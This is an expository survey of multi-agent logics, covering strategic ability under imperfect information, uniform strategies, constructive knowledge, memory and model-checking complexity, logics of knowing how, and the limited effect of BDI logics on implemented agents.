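Because model checking produces strategies, it can also generate plans for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Programmers usually write these plans by hand in languages like AgentSpeak, where a plan consists of a goal, the beliefs under which the plan applies, and a sequence of actions. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) describes a tool, ATLantis, that generates such plans automatically.

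The designer supplies a model of the environment and writes the goal as an ATL formula. ATLantis goes through every combination of what the agent might know and what it might consider possible, and uses MCMAS to find a strategy for each one. It turns each strategy into a plan whose conditions match the combination it was found for. All this happens before the agent starts, so while running, the agent only has to look up the plan that fits its current beliefs.

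Léveillé's example is a game on a grid of four rows and three columns. Two cooperating agents must reach a treasure and mine it together, and each may mine only once. They start at random positions and can see only along their own row and column. The goal formula is true if the two can reach a state in which both are at the treasure, neither has mined, and they can take the treasure in the next step.

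For one agent, ATLantis generated 11,025 plans in just under five minutes. There are 15 non-empty sets of possible rows and 7 of possible columns, which gives 105 combinations for each agent's position and 105², or 11,025, for both. A third agent on the same grid would raise the total to more than a million. Léveillé has not tested the tool on larger systems.

Some of the other limits come from MCMAS, which allows only one agent to be uncertain. Each agent therefore plans as if its partner knows everything. MCMAS also returns only one working strategy, which may not be sensible. In the example, one agent's plan begins with an attempt to move right from the edge of the grid, which leaves the agent where it is. If no strategy works for everything the agent considers possible, ATLantis looks for one that works for some particular guess. The environment must also be deterministic, and its designer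 must have described it correctly.

A coalition's strategy may also fail as one agent's plan, because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p means that the members can succeed if they choose their strategies *together*. Two agents that look up their plans separately may follow halves of different joint strategies. Léveillé notes that the agents would have to agree on a goal, but this is not enough if there are several ways to reach it.

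The generated agents also show little of the commitment that Bratman and the BDI logics describe. Whenever an agent's beliefs change, it drops all its intentions and takes up a new plan, so it often carries out only the first action of each plan. Looking up a plan takes little computation, so the agent does not need stable intentions to save deliberation. But each strategy guarantees success only if the agent follows it to the end. An agent that takes only the first steps of different strategies has no such guarantee, because it could in principle keep choosing plans that begin with a wasted move. In Léveillé's example the two agents reach the treasure, but the ATL formula alone does not ensure that they will.

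## Strategies under imperfect information (from 2003)

In ATL every agent always knows the current state. The courier facing the slow gate can force a delivery because it sees at the fork which corridor is open. If the lights failed, it would have to guess. *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) added knowledge to ATL to reason about agents that don't always know the current state. The resulting logic, ATEL, has a KNOW operator for each agent, and operators for what everyone in a group knows and for common knowledge, the counterpart of mutual belief. Model checking still takes polynomial time.

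ATEL works well for formulas that are only about knowledge. In one case study, two trains share a tunnel and a controller sets the traffic lights. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge used the MOCHA tool to show that a train knows the other train is outside the tunnel exactly when it is itself inside. ATEL's problem is what it implies about the abilities of an agent that lacks knowledge.

### A strategy the courier cannot follow

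Suppose the courier cannot tell *ForkL*, where the left corridor is open, from *ForkR*, where the right one is. The formula ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F *delivered* is still true in *Hall*, because a strategy in ATEL can be any rule that assigns moves to states, and the rule "turn left at *ForkL* and right at *ForkR*" leads to a delivery. But the courier cannot follow this rule without telling the forks apart. Adding KNOW does not help, because the formula is true in every state the courier considers possible, so KNOW(courier, ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F *delivered*) is true as well.

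Van der Hoek and Wooldridge recognized that an agent should make the same decision in states it cannot tell apart. They thought no ATEL formula could express this condition, and they did not build it into the semantics. Instead they suggested formulas for the knowledge an action requires, for example that an agent can open a safe in the next step only if it knows the key. A designer has to add such a formula for each case, which a better definition of ability would make unnecessary.

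Most later logics therefore admit only uniform strategies. An agent's strategy s is uniform if s(q) = s(q′) whenever the agent cannot tell q from q′, and a coalition's strategy is uniform if each member's strategy is uniform. The agent must have the same moves available in both states, since otherwise it could tell them apart by checking which moves it has.

Uniformity does not ensure that an agent knows which strategy will succeed. *Constructive Knowledge* (Jamroga and Ågotnes, 2007) illustrates this with a bank robber trying to open a safe whose code is 23087. The strategy "type 23087, whatever happens" is uniform, and it opens the safe. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind would work, but he does not know which one. Pacuit's lecture slides *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) give a simpler example with two face-down cards, an Ace and a Joker. The player picks one and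 wins if it is the Ace. She knows that she has a winning strategy, but she does not know which one it is.

In the next table, a strategy "wins from q" if it achieves the goal on every history that can result from following it from q. The last two columns apply the conditions to the courier that cannot see which corridor is open.

| Claim | Condition | *Hall* | *ForkL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some rule would win. | There is a rule, uniform or not, that wins from q. | True | True |
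| A winning strategy exists. | There is a uniform strategy that wins from q. | False | True |
| The agent knows that one exists. | For every q′ that the agent cannot tell from q, there is a uniform strategy that wins from q′. | False | True |
| The agent knows a strategy that wins. | There is a uniform strategy that wins from every q′ that the agent cannot tell from q. | False | False |

ATEL's ability operator expresses only the claim in the top row. The two claims about knowledge differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". At *ForkL* the courier knows that a winning strategy exists because "always turn left" wins from *ForkL* and "always turn right" wins from *ForkR*. Philosophers call this knowledge *de dicto*, and knowledge that a particular strategy wins *de re*.

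The courier has no winning strategy in the hall but gains one by walking to the fork. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe the same oddity with a robber who waits until the banker has set the code. The mere existence of a uniform strategy is therefore a poor measure of what an agent can do, but it still helps a designer see where a message would be useful. At *ForkL*, telling the courier "left" gives it a strategy it knows will win. In the hall, no message about the current state would be enough, because the gatekeeper has not yet chosen.

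### The effect of memory

In ATL, memory affects what agents can achieve only when they have imperfect information. Suppose the courier passes a lamp on its way from the hall to the fork. The lamp shows which corridor is open, but the courier cannot see it from the fork and cannot stop or turn back. If the courier remembers what the lamp showed, it can always deliver the parcel. Without memory, it has to make the same turn whichever corridor is open, so in the hall it has no strategy that guarantees delivery.

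Pierre-Yves Schobbens treated information and memory as independent choices in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall* (2004). Agents may have perfect or imperfect information, and they may remember the whole history or nothing, which gives four versions of ATL. The paper also covers agents whose memory has a fixed maximum size.

| Information | Memory | Model checking for ATL |
|---|---|---|
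| Perfect | None | P-complete |
| Perfect | Whole history | P-complete |
| Imperfect | None | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Imperfect | Fixed maximum size | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Imperfect | Whole history | Undecidable |

P-complete problems are among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. The two entries for perfect information follow from work by Alur and colleagues. Problems in Δ₂ᴾ can be solved in polynomial time by an algorithm that can repeatedly call a solver for NP problems, which are problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Schobbens had suggested that model checking for memoryless agents with imperfect information is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. Jamroga and Dix (2006) withdrew their earlier claim and proved him right in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ2P-complete*.

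The algorithm for memoryless agents starts with the innermost ability formula. It guesses a uniform strategy for the coalition, deletes every transition that the strategy rules out, and uses an ordinary CTL check to test whether the goal holds on every remaining history. The CTL check is fast, but there may be many strategies to try. An agent that can distinguish 20 situations and has two moves in each has 2²⁰ uniform strategies, or over a million, and with 40 situations it has over a trillion.

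Alur and colleagues had announced that model checking is undecidable for agents that remember everything, based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this formally. The proof turns any Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game and a formula that is true in that game exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm for model checking would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can.

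Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, proves that the problem remains undecidable for three or more players even if their memory is finite, as a real robot's is, so long as strategies may use any finite amount. It becomes decidable if the designer sets a maximum in advance. The courier with the lamp needs only one bit of memory. The designer can build this bit into the model by splitting each state according to what the courier remembers, and then treat the courier as memoryless. Schobbens also recommended giving each agent a fixed memory, as a realistic compromise.

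In Vester's results for ATL*, model checking with imperfect information is PSPACE-complete for agents with no memory or bounded memory, whereas it takes doubly exponential time for agents with perfect information and unlimited memory. Restricting memory therefore lowers the complexity by more than imperfect information raises it.

### Why working backwards fails

For the courier that cannot see which corridor is open, the ATL algorithm would start with *RoomB*. It would add *ForkL* because turning left works there and *ForkR* because turning right works there, and then add the hall. But the recorded moves conflict, because the courier has to make the same turn at both forks.

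An obvious repair is to add a state only if a single move works in all the states that the agent cannot tell from it. The algorithm would then correctly leave out both forks, but it would also stop there and miss some real abilities. The version with the lamp shows this. In *LampL* and *LampR*, the courier sees that the left or the right corridor, respectively, is open. Let ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F *delivered* mean that the courier, without memory, knows a winning strategy.

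| State | Does the courier know a winning strategy now? | Can it make sure that it knows one in the next state? |
|---|---|---|
| *Hall* | No, since its strategy must fix one turn for both forks. | Yes, since it will see the lamp. |
| *LampL* | Yes: "turn left at the fork". | No, since at the fork it forgets what it saw. |
| *ForkL* | No | No, since it may get stuck. |

The algorithm relies on the law that a coalition that has not yet reached its goal has the ability to reach it if and only if it can force a next state in which it has that ability. This law fails in both directions in the lamp example. The courier has the ability at *LampL* but loses it one step later. In the hall, the courier lacks an ability that it is sure to have in the next state.

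*Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus*, by Bulling and Jamroga, adds fixed-point operators to the part of ATL that concerns only the next step. The resulting language can define abilities in terms of repeated one-step abilities, including some that ATL with imperfect information cannot express. In another paper, Bulling and Jamroga prove that different notions of ability lead to logics with different valid formulas, so the choice of notion affects which general laws of games hold as well as conclusions about particular cases.

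### What a coalition knows

A group can know a winning strategy in several senses. Schobbens's version requires every member to know that the same uniform strategy wins, so the strategy must win from every state that at least one member considers possible. Common knowledge also requires it to win from every state that some member thinks another member might consider possible, and so on along any chain of this kind. Distributed knowledge, which is what the members would know if they pooled their information, requires it to win only from the states that none of them can rule out.

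Jamroga and Ågotnes use a card game with two cooperating robots, a and b. Each gets one card from a deck of Ace, King and Queen, and sees only its own. Normally the Ace beats both other cards and the King beats the Queen. Robot a may swap its card for the one left in the deck, while robot b may change the rules so that the Queen beats the Ace. They move at the same time, and both win if a then has the better card.

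| Deal (a's card, b's card) | Distributed knowledge of a winning strategy | Everyone knows one | Common knowledge of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace, Queen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Queen, King | Yes | No | No |

When a holds the Ace and b the Queen, both robots know it is enough for a to keep its card and b to leave the rules alone, because this works in every deal that either considers possible. But a thinks b might hold the King, and in that case b would think a might hold the Queen. No single plan works when a holds the Queen, because a must swap its card if b has the King and keep it if b has the Ace, and a cannot tell which b has. If a actually holds the Queen and b the King, a does not know what to do, but b can work out a strategy for both robots in which a should swap a Queen and keep an Ace.

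The kind of knowledge a team needs depends on whether it can communicate. Distributed knowledge is enough if the robots can discuss their cards before they move, and b's knowledge is enough if b can give the orders. If they have to coordinate in silence, Jamroga and Ågotnes suggest something like common knowledge. Even this may not be enough if several joint strategies would work, because the robots also need a convention or agreement about which to follow.

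The people who identify a strategy may also differ from those who carry it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that cannot tell whether the market is bad, good for small firms, or dominated by a few large ones. One consultant can recognize only the bad market, and another only the dominated market. When the market is good for small firms, neither consultant can recommend the right strategy alone, but together they can rule out the other two possibilities and advise the company to start its own production. When the market is bad, the company would have to wait now and produce later, but the two situations look the same to it, so even the consultants' combined knowledge does not give it a complete memoryless plan. They can still advise it to wait and consult them again.

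### Constructive knowledge

Jamroga and van der Hoek's *Agents that Know How to Play* (2004) had proposed a logic with a separate ability operator for each combination of the group that acts, the group that identifies the strategy, and the kind of knowledge involved. Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted to build all these notions from a few simple operators. This is hard because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ combines "there is a strategy" and "it guarantees the result" in a single operator, so KNOW can't be placed between them as it can in stit logic. Herzig and Troquard's *Knowing How to Play* (2006) uses a logic of agency to require uniform choices.

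The solution in *Constructive Knowledge* is to evaluate formulas at sets of states as well as at single states. At a set Q, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p is true if one uniform strategy for A achieves p from every state in Q. The new operator, written CKNOW here, then has a simple definition:

CKNOW(a, φ) is true at q if and only if φ is true at the *set* of states that a cannot tell from q.

Ordinary KNOW(a, φ) still requires φ to be true at each of these states separately. At *ForkL*, KNOW(courier, ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F *delivered*) is true because each fork has a strategy that works there, while CKNOW(courier, ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F *delivered*) is false because no single strategy works at both. The name comes from constructive mathematics, in which one proves that an object exists by producing it.

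Combinations of the operators can describe what agents know about one another's abilities. KNOW(a, CKNOW(b, ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F *win*)) means that a knows that b knows how to win. With CKNOW in place of KNOW, it means that a can identify a strategy that b knows to be winning. The logic also has matching operators for the three kinds of group knowledge. It is strictly more expressive than Jamroga and van der Hoek's, but model checking remains Δ₂ᴾ-complete.

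Negation behaves strangely in this logic. The sentence *leftopen* is not true at the set containing both forks, because it is false at *ForkR*. By the rule for negation, ¬*leftopen* is therefore true at the set. So at *ForkL*, the courier "constructively knows" that the left corridor is closed when it is in fact open. By the same argument, it also "knows" that the right corridor is closed. Constructive knowledge therefore violates axiom T, although it satisfies the KD45 axioms.

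Jamroga and Ågotnes show that T holds again if one bans formulas in which negation or conjunction directly follows CKNOW. The ban does not reduce expressive power, because CKNOW(a, ¬p) is equivalent to ¬CKNOW(a, p), which just means that a does not constructively know p. This is a good repair for a specification language. It also suggests that CKNOW is best understood as a way to state which strategies an agent can identify, since applying it to ordinary facts expresses nothing that KNOW cannot. KNOW(a, p) can be defined as CKNOW(a, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(p U p)), because the temporal operator causes p to be evaluated in each state separately.

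### Restoring decidability

Designers who need agents with full memory can restrict who knows what. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) lists several restrictions that make ATL decidable:

- *Distributed knowledge.* The members of a coalition share all their information and act on it together.
- *Hierarchical knowledge.* One can rank the agents so that each knows at least as much as the next. The front courier might see everything the rear one sees, and also the corridor ahead.
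- *Broadcasting.* Agents pass on information to everyone. In a closely related case, all actions are public, as in a card game where the players hide their cards but bid aloud.

*Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (2010) proves that model checking is decidable for coalitions that act on their distributed knowledge. Such a coalition works like a single player, so an algorithm can replace its history with the set of states the player still considers possible. *Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable* shows that model checking is undecidable for agents with perfect recall even if each member's choices depend only on what is common knowledge in the coalition. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) gives a general theorem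 that transfers decidability from classes of games with imperfect information, including hierarchical ones, to ATL*.

These restrictions suit some systems much better than others. Sharing all information is realistic for two programs on a fast network, but not for couriers whose radio loses messages. A hierarchy is natural between a supervisor and its workers, but it excludes the two card-playing robots, because each sees a card the other cannot.

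### Faster answers for memoryless agents

Decidable problems can still take too long to solve, so researchers also look for faster tests. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) contrasts an agent that can identify and execute a winning strategy with one that might succeed "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". Testing whether lucky guesses could succeed is the same as assuming perfect information, so it is as fast as ordinary ATL model checking. The test gives an upper bound on the agent's abilities. If a courier with perfect information cannot force a delivery, as with the fast gate, neither can one that cannot see the corridors.

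A lower bound is a test that succeeds only if the agent knows a winning strategy. If the lower test succeeds or the upper one fails, that settles the question without a full search. The courier at a dark fork by the slow gate passes the upper test and must fail any correct lower test, so the approximations leave this case open and one still has to try both turns.

Another way to reduce the search is to allow only "natural" strategies, which are short lists of rules such as "if the lamp is green, turn left; otherwise turn right". Jamroga and others proposed these partly because people cannot follow a strategy with a million entries. Limiting the number of rules keeps the search small, but a negative answer then means only that no simple strategy works.

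*Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* (2014) reports virtually no earlier practical attempts at this kind of model checking. Its algorithm searches the uniform strategies, uses a simple technique to skip some, and returns a winning strategy if there is one. Tests on a simple, scalable family of models gave promising results. MCMAS, on which Léveillé's plan generator relies, also implements the memoryless semantics.

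Research published in 2025 and 2026 mostly extends the memoryless approach. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* defines a strategy directly on an agent's local states, which contain only what the agent can observe, so every strategy is automatically uniform. *I Would If I Could* (2026) also allows the actions available to agents to change. Its algorithm must work out the effects of a change before it guesses a strategy, because the change may add or remove strategies.

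*Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) establishes the first formal connection in strategy logic between imperfect information and hyperproperties, properties that compare several runs of a system. Uniformity is a hyperproperty because it requires an agent to make the same move in any two runs that look the same to that agent. Computer security uses hyperproperties to state that no secret leaks, for example by requiring that runs with different secrets look the same to an outsider.

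Like the bounds for ordinary ATL, these complexity results assume an explicit list of states. If the model is instead a program in one simple language, model checking ATL with perfect information is complete for exponential time. Huang, Chen and Su had claimed that model checking both ATL and ATL* with imperfect information is complete for *nondeterministic* exponential time. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) identifies problems in this classification and derives corrected bounds, which depend on how the logic separates formulas about strategies from formulas about histories.

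## Logics of knowing how (from 2015)

In 2015 the logician Yanjing Wang proposed a language with a single operator for "the agent knows how to achieve q given p". This language is simpler than a logic with an operator for constructive knowledge, where expressing that an agent knows how to win requires combining that operator with one for strategies. Researchers in artificial intelligence had by then spent decades studying what an agent needs to know in order to act.

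### What an agent must know to act

Most early planning programs worked as if they had complete information. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, illustrates the problem with this assumption using a locked safe. A person may be physically able to dial the combination but not know it. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had noticed the problem in 1969, but Moore objects that on their account anyone who can work a dial can open the safe.

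A designer could list "knows the combination" as a precondition of opening safes, "knows the number" as a precondition of making phone calls, and so on. Moore replaces such lists with one principle, that the agent must know which action a description refers to. "Dial the combination" does not identify an action for someone who doesn't know the combination, whereas "dial 11L-22R-33L" does. He then defines what an agent can achieve by a plan:

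- *A simple action a.* The agent knows which action a is, and knows that doing it will bring about p.
- *A sequence a; b.* By doing a, the agent can bring it about that it can achieve p by doing b.
- *A conditional "if q then a else b".* The agent knows whether q is true, and can achieve p by the corresponding branch.

The rule for sequences allows the agent to learn while carrying out the plan. Someone with the combination on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling, although he doesn't know at the start what he will dial. The rule for conditionals excludes plans with a test the agent cannot evaluate. KARO's CAN operator allowed such plans.

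In the 1990s Singh argued in *Know-How* that theories like Moore's are better suited to agents that plan everything in advance than to agents that react to a changing world. He represents an agent's options as a tree. The agent does the action at the root, sees what has happened, and picks a branch. For example, a sailor might head straight for the equator and set his sails there according to the wind. An agent has the ability to achieve p if some finite tree lets it force p. Singh calls this raw ability, because it ignores whether the agent would pick the right branch, and he adds the agent's beliefs to turn it into know-how. Raw ability also covers whatever is bound to happen, such as the return of Halley's comet.

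*Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) describes an agent that knows that one of two doors hides a treasure and the other a monster, and that can look through a window to find out which is which. Under the paper's definition, an agent can achieve a goal if there is a rule for choosing actions such that the agent knows both that following the rule will lead to a situation where it knows the goal holds, and that it will know what to do next at every step.

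The agent need not know how many steps this will take. Suppose a tree will fall after some finite number of chops, and the agent does not know how many but can check whether the tree is down. It can fell the tree by checking and chopping in turn. A definition based on a known number of steps would miss this case, because the agent knows that some number of chops is enough but does not know of any particular number that it is enough. An agent that cannot check lacks the ability, since it would never know that the tree was down. Moore's rule for loops only unrolls them one round at a time, and Lespérance and colleagues point out that his axioms do not rule out an agent that "knows how" to complete a loop that never ends.

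They also distinguish smart agents from dumb ones. Suppose the instruction is to look through the window, pick a door, and end up at the treasure. A smart agent thinks ahead and picks the right door, while a dumb agent picks arbitrarily and may meet the monster. Someone who delegates to a dumb agent therefore has to specify the choice.

### One operator for knowing how

Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, uses models that contain only states and labelled arrows for actions. Such an "ability map" represents what the agent knows about its own actions and their possible outcomes. The central definition is:

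KH(p, q) is true if and only if there is a finite sequence of actions that, from every state where p is true, never gets stuck and always ends in a state where q is true.

"Never gets stuck" means that after each step, whatever its outcome, the next action in the sequence is possible. One sequence has to work from all the p-states, as with a winning strategy that an agent knows *de re*. Wang's example is a doctor who has two treatments for the same symptom. Each treatment cures the patient only if the symptom has a particular cause, and the wrong one may kill. A doctor who knows only the symptom does not know how to cure the patient.

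The courier robot's fork has the same structure. The actions *carryleft* and *carryright* carry the parcel all the way through a corridor to room B.

| State | *carryleft* leads to | *carryright* leads to |
|---|---|---|
| ForkL (left corridor open) | RoomB | Nowhere |
| ForkR (right corridor open) | Nowhere | RoomB |
| RoomB | Nowhere | Nowhere |

Let *atfork* be true in both fork states. KH(*atfork* ∧ *leftopen*, *delivered*) is true because *carryleft* works from ForkL, and KH(*atfork* ∧ *rightopen*, *delivered*) is true because *carryright* works from ForkR. But KH(*atfork*, *delivered*) is false because the empty plan leaves the parcel at the fork, and every other plan begins with one of the two actions and so gets stuck in one of the two states.

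Wang's axioms use the abbreviation ALL p for KH(¬p, ⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction. No plan can end in a state where a contradiction is true, so ALL p holds only if there are no ¬p-states to start from, meaning p is true everywhere.

| Axiom | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| (ALL p ∧ ALL(p → q)) → ALL q | If p is true everywhere and p implies q everywhere, q is true everywhere. |
| ALL p → p | What is true everywhere is true here. |
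| ALL(p → q) → KH(p, q) | If every p-state is already a q-state, the agent knows how to get from p to q, by doing nothing. |
| (KH(p, r) ∧ KH(r, q)) → KH(p, q) | Know-how composes. |
| KH(p, q) → ALL KH(p, q) | If the agent has this know-how in one state, it has it in all. |
| ¬KH(p, q) → ALL ¬KH(p, q) | If it lacks this know-how in one state, it lacks it in all. |

Composition holds because the agent can carry out the plan from p to r and then the plan from r to q. Since the first plan always ends in an r-state, the agent can always complete the second. By contrast, KH(p, q) and KH(p, r) do not imply KH(p, q ∧ r). For example, a courier may know how to get to room B and how to get to room C, but it cannot be in both at once.

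Wang proved that these axioms, with the usual rules, are sound and complete. His proof builds a model by inventing an action for each KH(p, q) that has to be true, leading from every p-state to every q-state. Inventing actions also makes satisfiability easy to test. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (Areces, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that a list of claims of the form KH(p, q) is satisfiable exactly when some model has, for each claim, either a q-state or no p-states. A list of denials needs only a state where p is true and q is false for each denied KH(p, q), since otherwise the empty plan would succeed. Mixed lists are harder to test because composition can combine two permitted claims into one that the list denies.

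Model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore probably harder than satisfiability, which is very unusual. The model fixes the actions, and an algorithm has to find one sequence of them that works from all the p-states. It must track which states the agent might have reached, and a model with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states.

### What counts as a plan

Wang's plans are fixed sequences of actions, like those of a robot without sensors, which makes this sense of knowing how very strict. Nobody knows how to solve a scrambled Rubik's cube in this sense, because a fixed sequence of turns takes different positions to different positions and so can solve only one of them. *Achieving while maintaining* (2016) extends the operator to goals that the agent must reach while keeping some condition true. It gives the example of an old car that takes at most three turns of the key to start.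 The driver knows how to start it by turning the key until the engine runs, but a fixed plan of three turns can't be completed if the engine starts on the first.

Allowing branches solves these cases, but the model then needs an epistemic relation for what the agent can tell apart when it reaches a branch. In 2017 Fervari, Herzig, Li and Wang based knowing how on strategies, which can continue for as long as necessary. The agent can follow a strategy if it is uniform.

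*Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023) keeps plans as fixed sequences of actions but adds that the agent may be unable to tell some of them apart. A plan then gives the agent know-how only if every plan the agent cannot distinguish from it also works. Composition can then fail. A cook may know how to do each of two steps but mix up their order, and if the wrong order spoils the dish, she does not know how to make it.

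The next table shows whether KH(*start*, *delivered*) holds in each version, where *start* describes the courier's starting position. In the first case, the courier does not know which corridor is open but can look. In the second, it must push a jammed door an unknown number of times, with no upper limit, and can check after each push. In the third, the left corridor is always open, but the courier confuses the plan for going left with the plan for going right.

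| What counts as a plan | It can look | Jammed door | Confused plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sequence | False | False | True |
| A finite plan with branches | True | False | True |
| A uniform strategy | True | True | True |
| A fixed sequence, with confusion between plans | False | False | False |

Strategies fit the ordinary use of "knows how" best in the first two cases, but only the last version gives the right answer in the third. A more realistic theory would combine the two by requiring a strategy that the agent can tell apart from strategies that fail.

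### Know-how in groups

Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao studied what a group knows how to do when its members pool their information. Suppose two couriers are carrying a crate, and the front one has seen which corridor is open but the rear one steers. Neither knows how to deliver the crate alone, but together they do. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) gives a sound and complete logic that connects distributed knowledge, the strategies a coalition has, and the strategies it knows will work. Naumov and Tao leave the case of "incognito" members, who share information with the coalition but take no part in its actions, for future work.

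Their framework covers a single joint step, whereas Wang's covers many steps by one agent. Liu and Wang (2025) combine the two in *Distributed Knowing How*. A group's strategy may have many steps, and each step may be an action that only a subgroup can perform, such as two couriers lifting a crate too heavy for one. Their proof system is complete and closely resembles the one for distributed knowledge of facts. *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δ₂ᴾ-Complete* (2026) establishes the complexity of model checking, which is in the same class as model checking ATL for memoryless coalitions with imperfect information. The complexity of satisfiability is still open.

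As with distributed knowledge in ATL, the pair can use this know-how only if the front courier reports what it saw. In ordinary speech, "we know how to do it" usually implies that the members have already pooled their information.

### How much of ordinary know-how this captures

These logics concern know-how that aims at a goal, such as opening a door or curing a disease. Wang's survey *Beyond knowing that* (2016) sets aside knowing how a computer works, how happy someone is, or how to behave at the dinner table. The operator is heavily idealised, since an agent counts as knowing how to achieve a goal whenever the ability map contains a plan that works, however hard that plan is to find. Wang calls this a new kind of logical omniscience. The empty plan, which is to do nothing, is also allowed, so people count as knowing how to digest. One can exclude such cases by requiring that some p-state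 not already be a q-state, much as the deliberative stit operator excludes what is settled.

The most obvious omission is skill. Moore imagines an expert on piano playing who knows the notation and the best fingerings but has never practised. He holds that this person lacks a skill rather than knowledge, and he treats skills as physical preconditions of actions. But most people use "knowing how to play the piano" to mean having the practised skill. Skill does have a place in Wang's models, because it determines which actions the map contains. Wang also suggests that one swimmer knows better how to swim than another if she can swim in harsher conditions, which means that her know-how has a weaker precondition. This treatment is enough for a robot whose manufacturer supplies its basic movements, but it doesn't explain what it is to have a skill or represent how well someone plays.

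Another objection is that KH demands too much reliability. A surgeon whose operation succeeds 95% of the time surely knows how to perform it, but KH is false if a single possible outcome is bad. Wang insists on a guarantee because someone who buys a winning lottery ticket did not know how to win. He can reply that know-how has tacit preconditions. A person who knows how to get from the airport to the centre of Taipei assumes that the trains are running, and the surgeon may similarly assume that there are no complications. This works when one can describe the exceptions in advance, but a precondition as broad as "nothing goes wrong" would make almost anything count as know-how, including buying a lottery ticket in order to win. Klassen's 2021 thesis, *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, offers a better approach, which defines knowing how in terms of belief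 and distinguishes plausible from implausible behaviour of the environment. The surgeon's rare failures can then count as implausible, and so can the lottery win. Wang leaves probabilities to future work.

Philosophers also dispute whether know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. Intellectualists such as Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson think it is. On their view, knowing how to open a safe is knowing, of some way of doing it, that it opens the safe. They point out that a pianist with a broken arm can't play but still knows how to, so know-how cannot simply be ability. Their opponents can answer that the pianist has a conditional ability to play given a healthy arm, and Wang's precondition expresses this condition.

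On the other side, Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that people act intelligently without first considering rules. An intellectualist can reply that one may know a fact without thinking about it at the time. Singh sides with Ryle and adds that know-how is as basic as knowledge of facts when we explain behaviour. A man might leave his umbrella closed in the rain because he doesn't believe it is raining, wants to get wet, or doesn't know how to open it. This shows that explanations need know-how, but not that know-how differs in kind from knowledge of facts, since the man may not know that pressing the button opens the umbrella.

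Moore's definition is intellectualist because it defines ability in terms of knowing which action to take and knowing its result. Wang draws on both camps without trying to settle the dispute, and his logic is compatible with either view. If the ability map records what the agent knows about its actions, KH(p, q) means that there is a plan the agent knows will work. If the map records what the agent can do, the same formula means that the agent has a dependable conditional ability. The axioms are the same on both readings.

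## Why the logics had little effect on working agents

Researchers often claim that logics of belief, desire and intention had little effect on the agents people built. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an effect. Hardly any agents reason in such a logic while they run. Some researchers use the logics to specify or check programs, but few system builders seem to. Designers have, however, several times taken an idea from a logic, such as a rule about when to drop a goal, and programmed it in their own way.

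### The evidence for a gap

Rao and Georgeff, who invented the best-known BDI logic, wrote in *BDI Agents* (1995) that theories and implementations had developed in parallel "with little or no connection between them". They added that many system builders saw little practical relevance in logics without complete axioms or efficient methods of computation. When Rao introduced the programming language AgentSpeak(L), usually called AgentSpeak, a year later, he still saw a large gap between theory and practice. He blamed this mainly on the complexity of theorem proving and model checking, and pointed out that working systems stored beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures instead of treating them as modal operators.

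*The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, 1999) is a panel discussion of the state of the BDI model. In it, Martha Pollack, who had designed an agent architecture with Bratman, welcomed formal underpinnings but warned that "unless they underpin specific algorithms and heuristics they seem unlikely to have much impact". In 2017 Herzig and colleagues concluded that the practical and formal approaches had evolved separately and that neither had influenced the other.

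All this evidence is testimony from researchers, none of whom counted how many developers used a logic. Researchers who report a gap between the logics and working agents often propose a way to close it, which gives them a reason to exaggerate it. But the testimony covers 22 years, and Rao and Georgeff reported the gap even though they had good reason to claim success for their own logic.

De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020) disagree in their survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, writing that new semantics led to new features in agent languages and vice versa. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because much of the semantics in their survey is operational, meaning that it specifies which steps a program can take next, whereas Herzig and colleagues are concerned with modal logics.

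The 1991 logic also cannot have inspired the basic design of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first implemented BDI systems, because Georgeff and Amy Lansky described PRS in 1986. PRS and its successor dMARS later diagnosed faults on the space shuttle, managed telecommunications networks and simulated air combat. In the combat simulator, programmers replaced FORTRAN rules for pilots' reasoning with plans, and the time to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. That improvement came from the language for writing plans, which a programmer can use without knowing modal logic.

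### From the theory to a program

Rao and Georgeff tried to close the gap by designing an interpreter, a program that runs the agent, to match their theory. It repeats these steps:

1. Generate options from the latest events.
2. Choose some of the options by deliberation.
3. Add them to the agent's intentions.
4. Perform an intended action, if there is one to perform now.
5. Take in new events.
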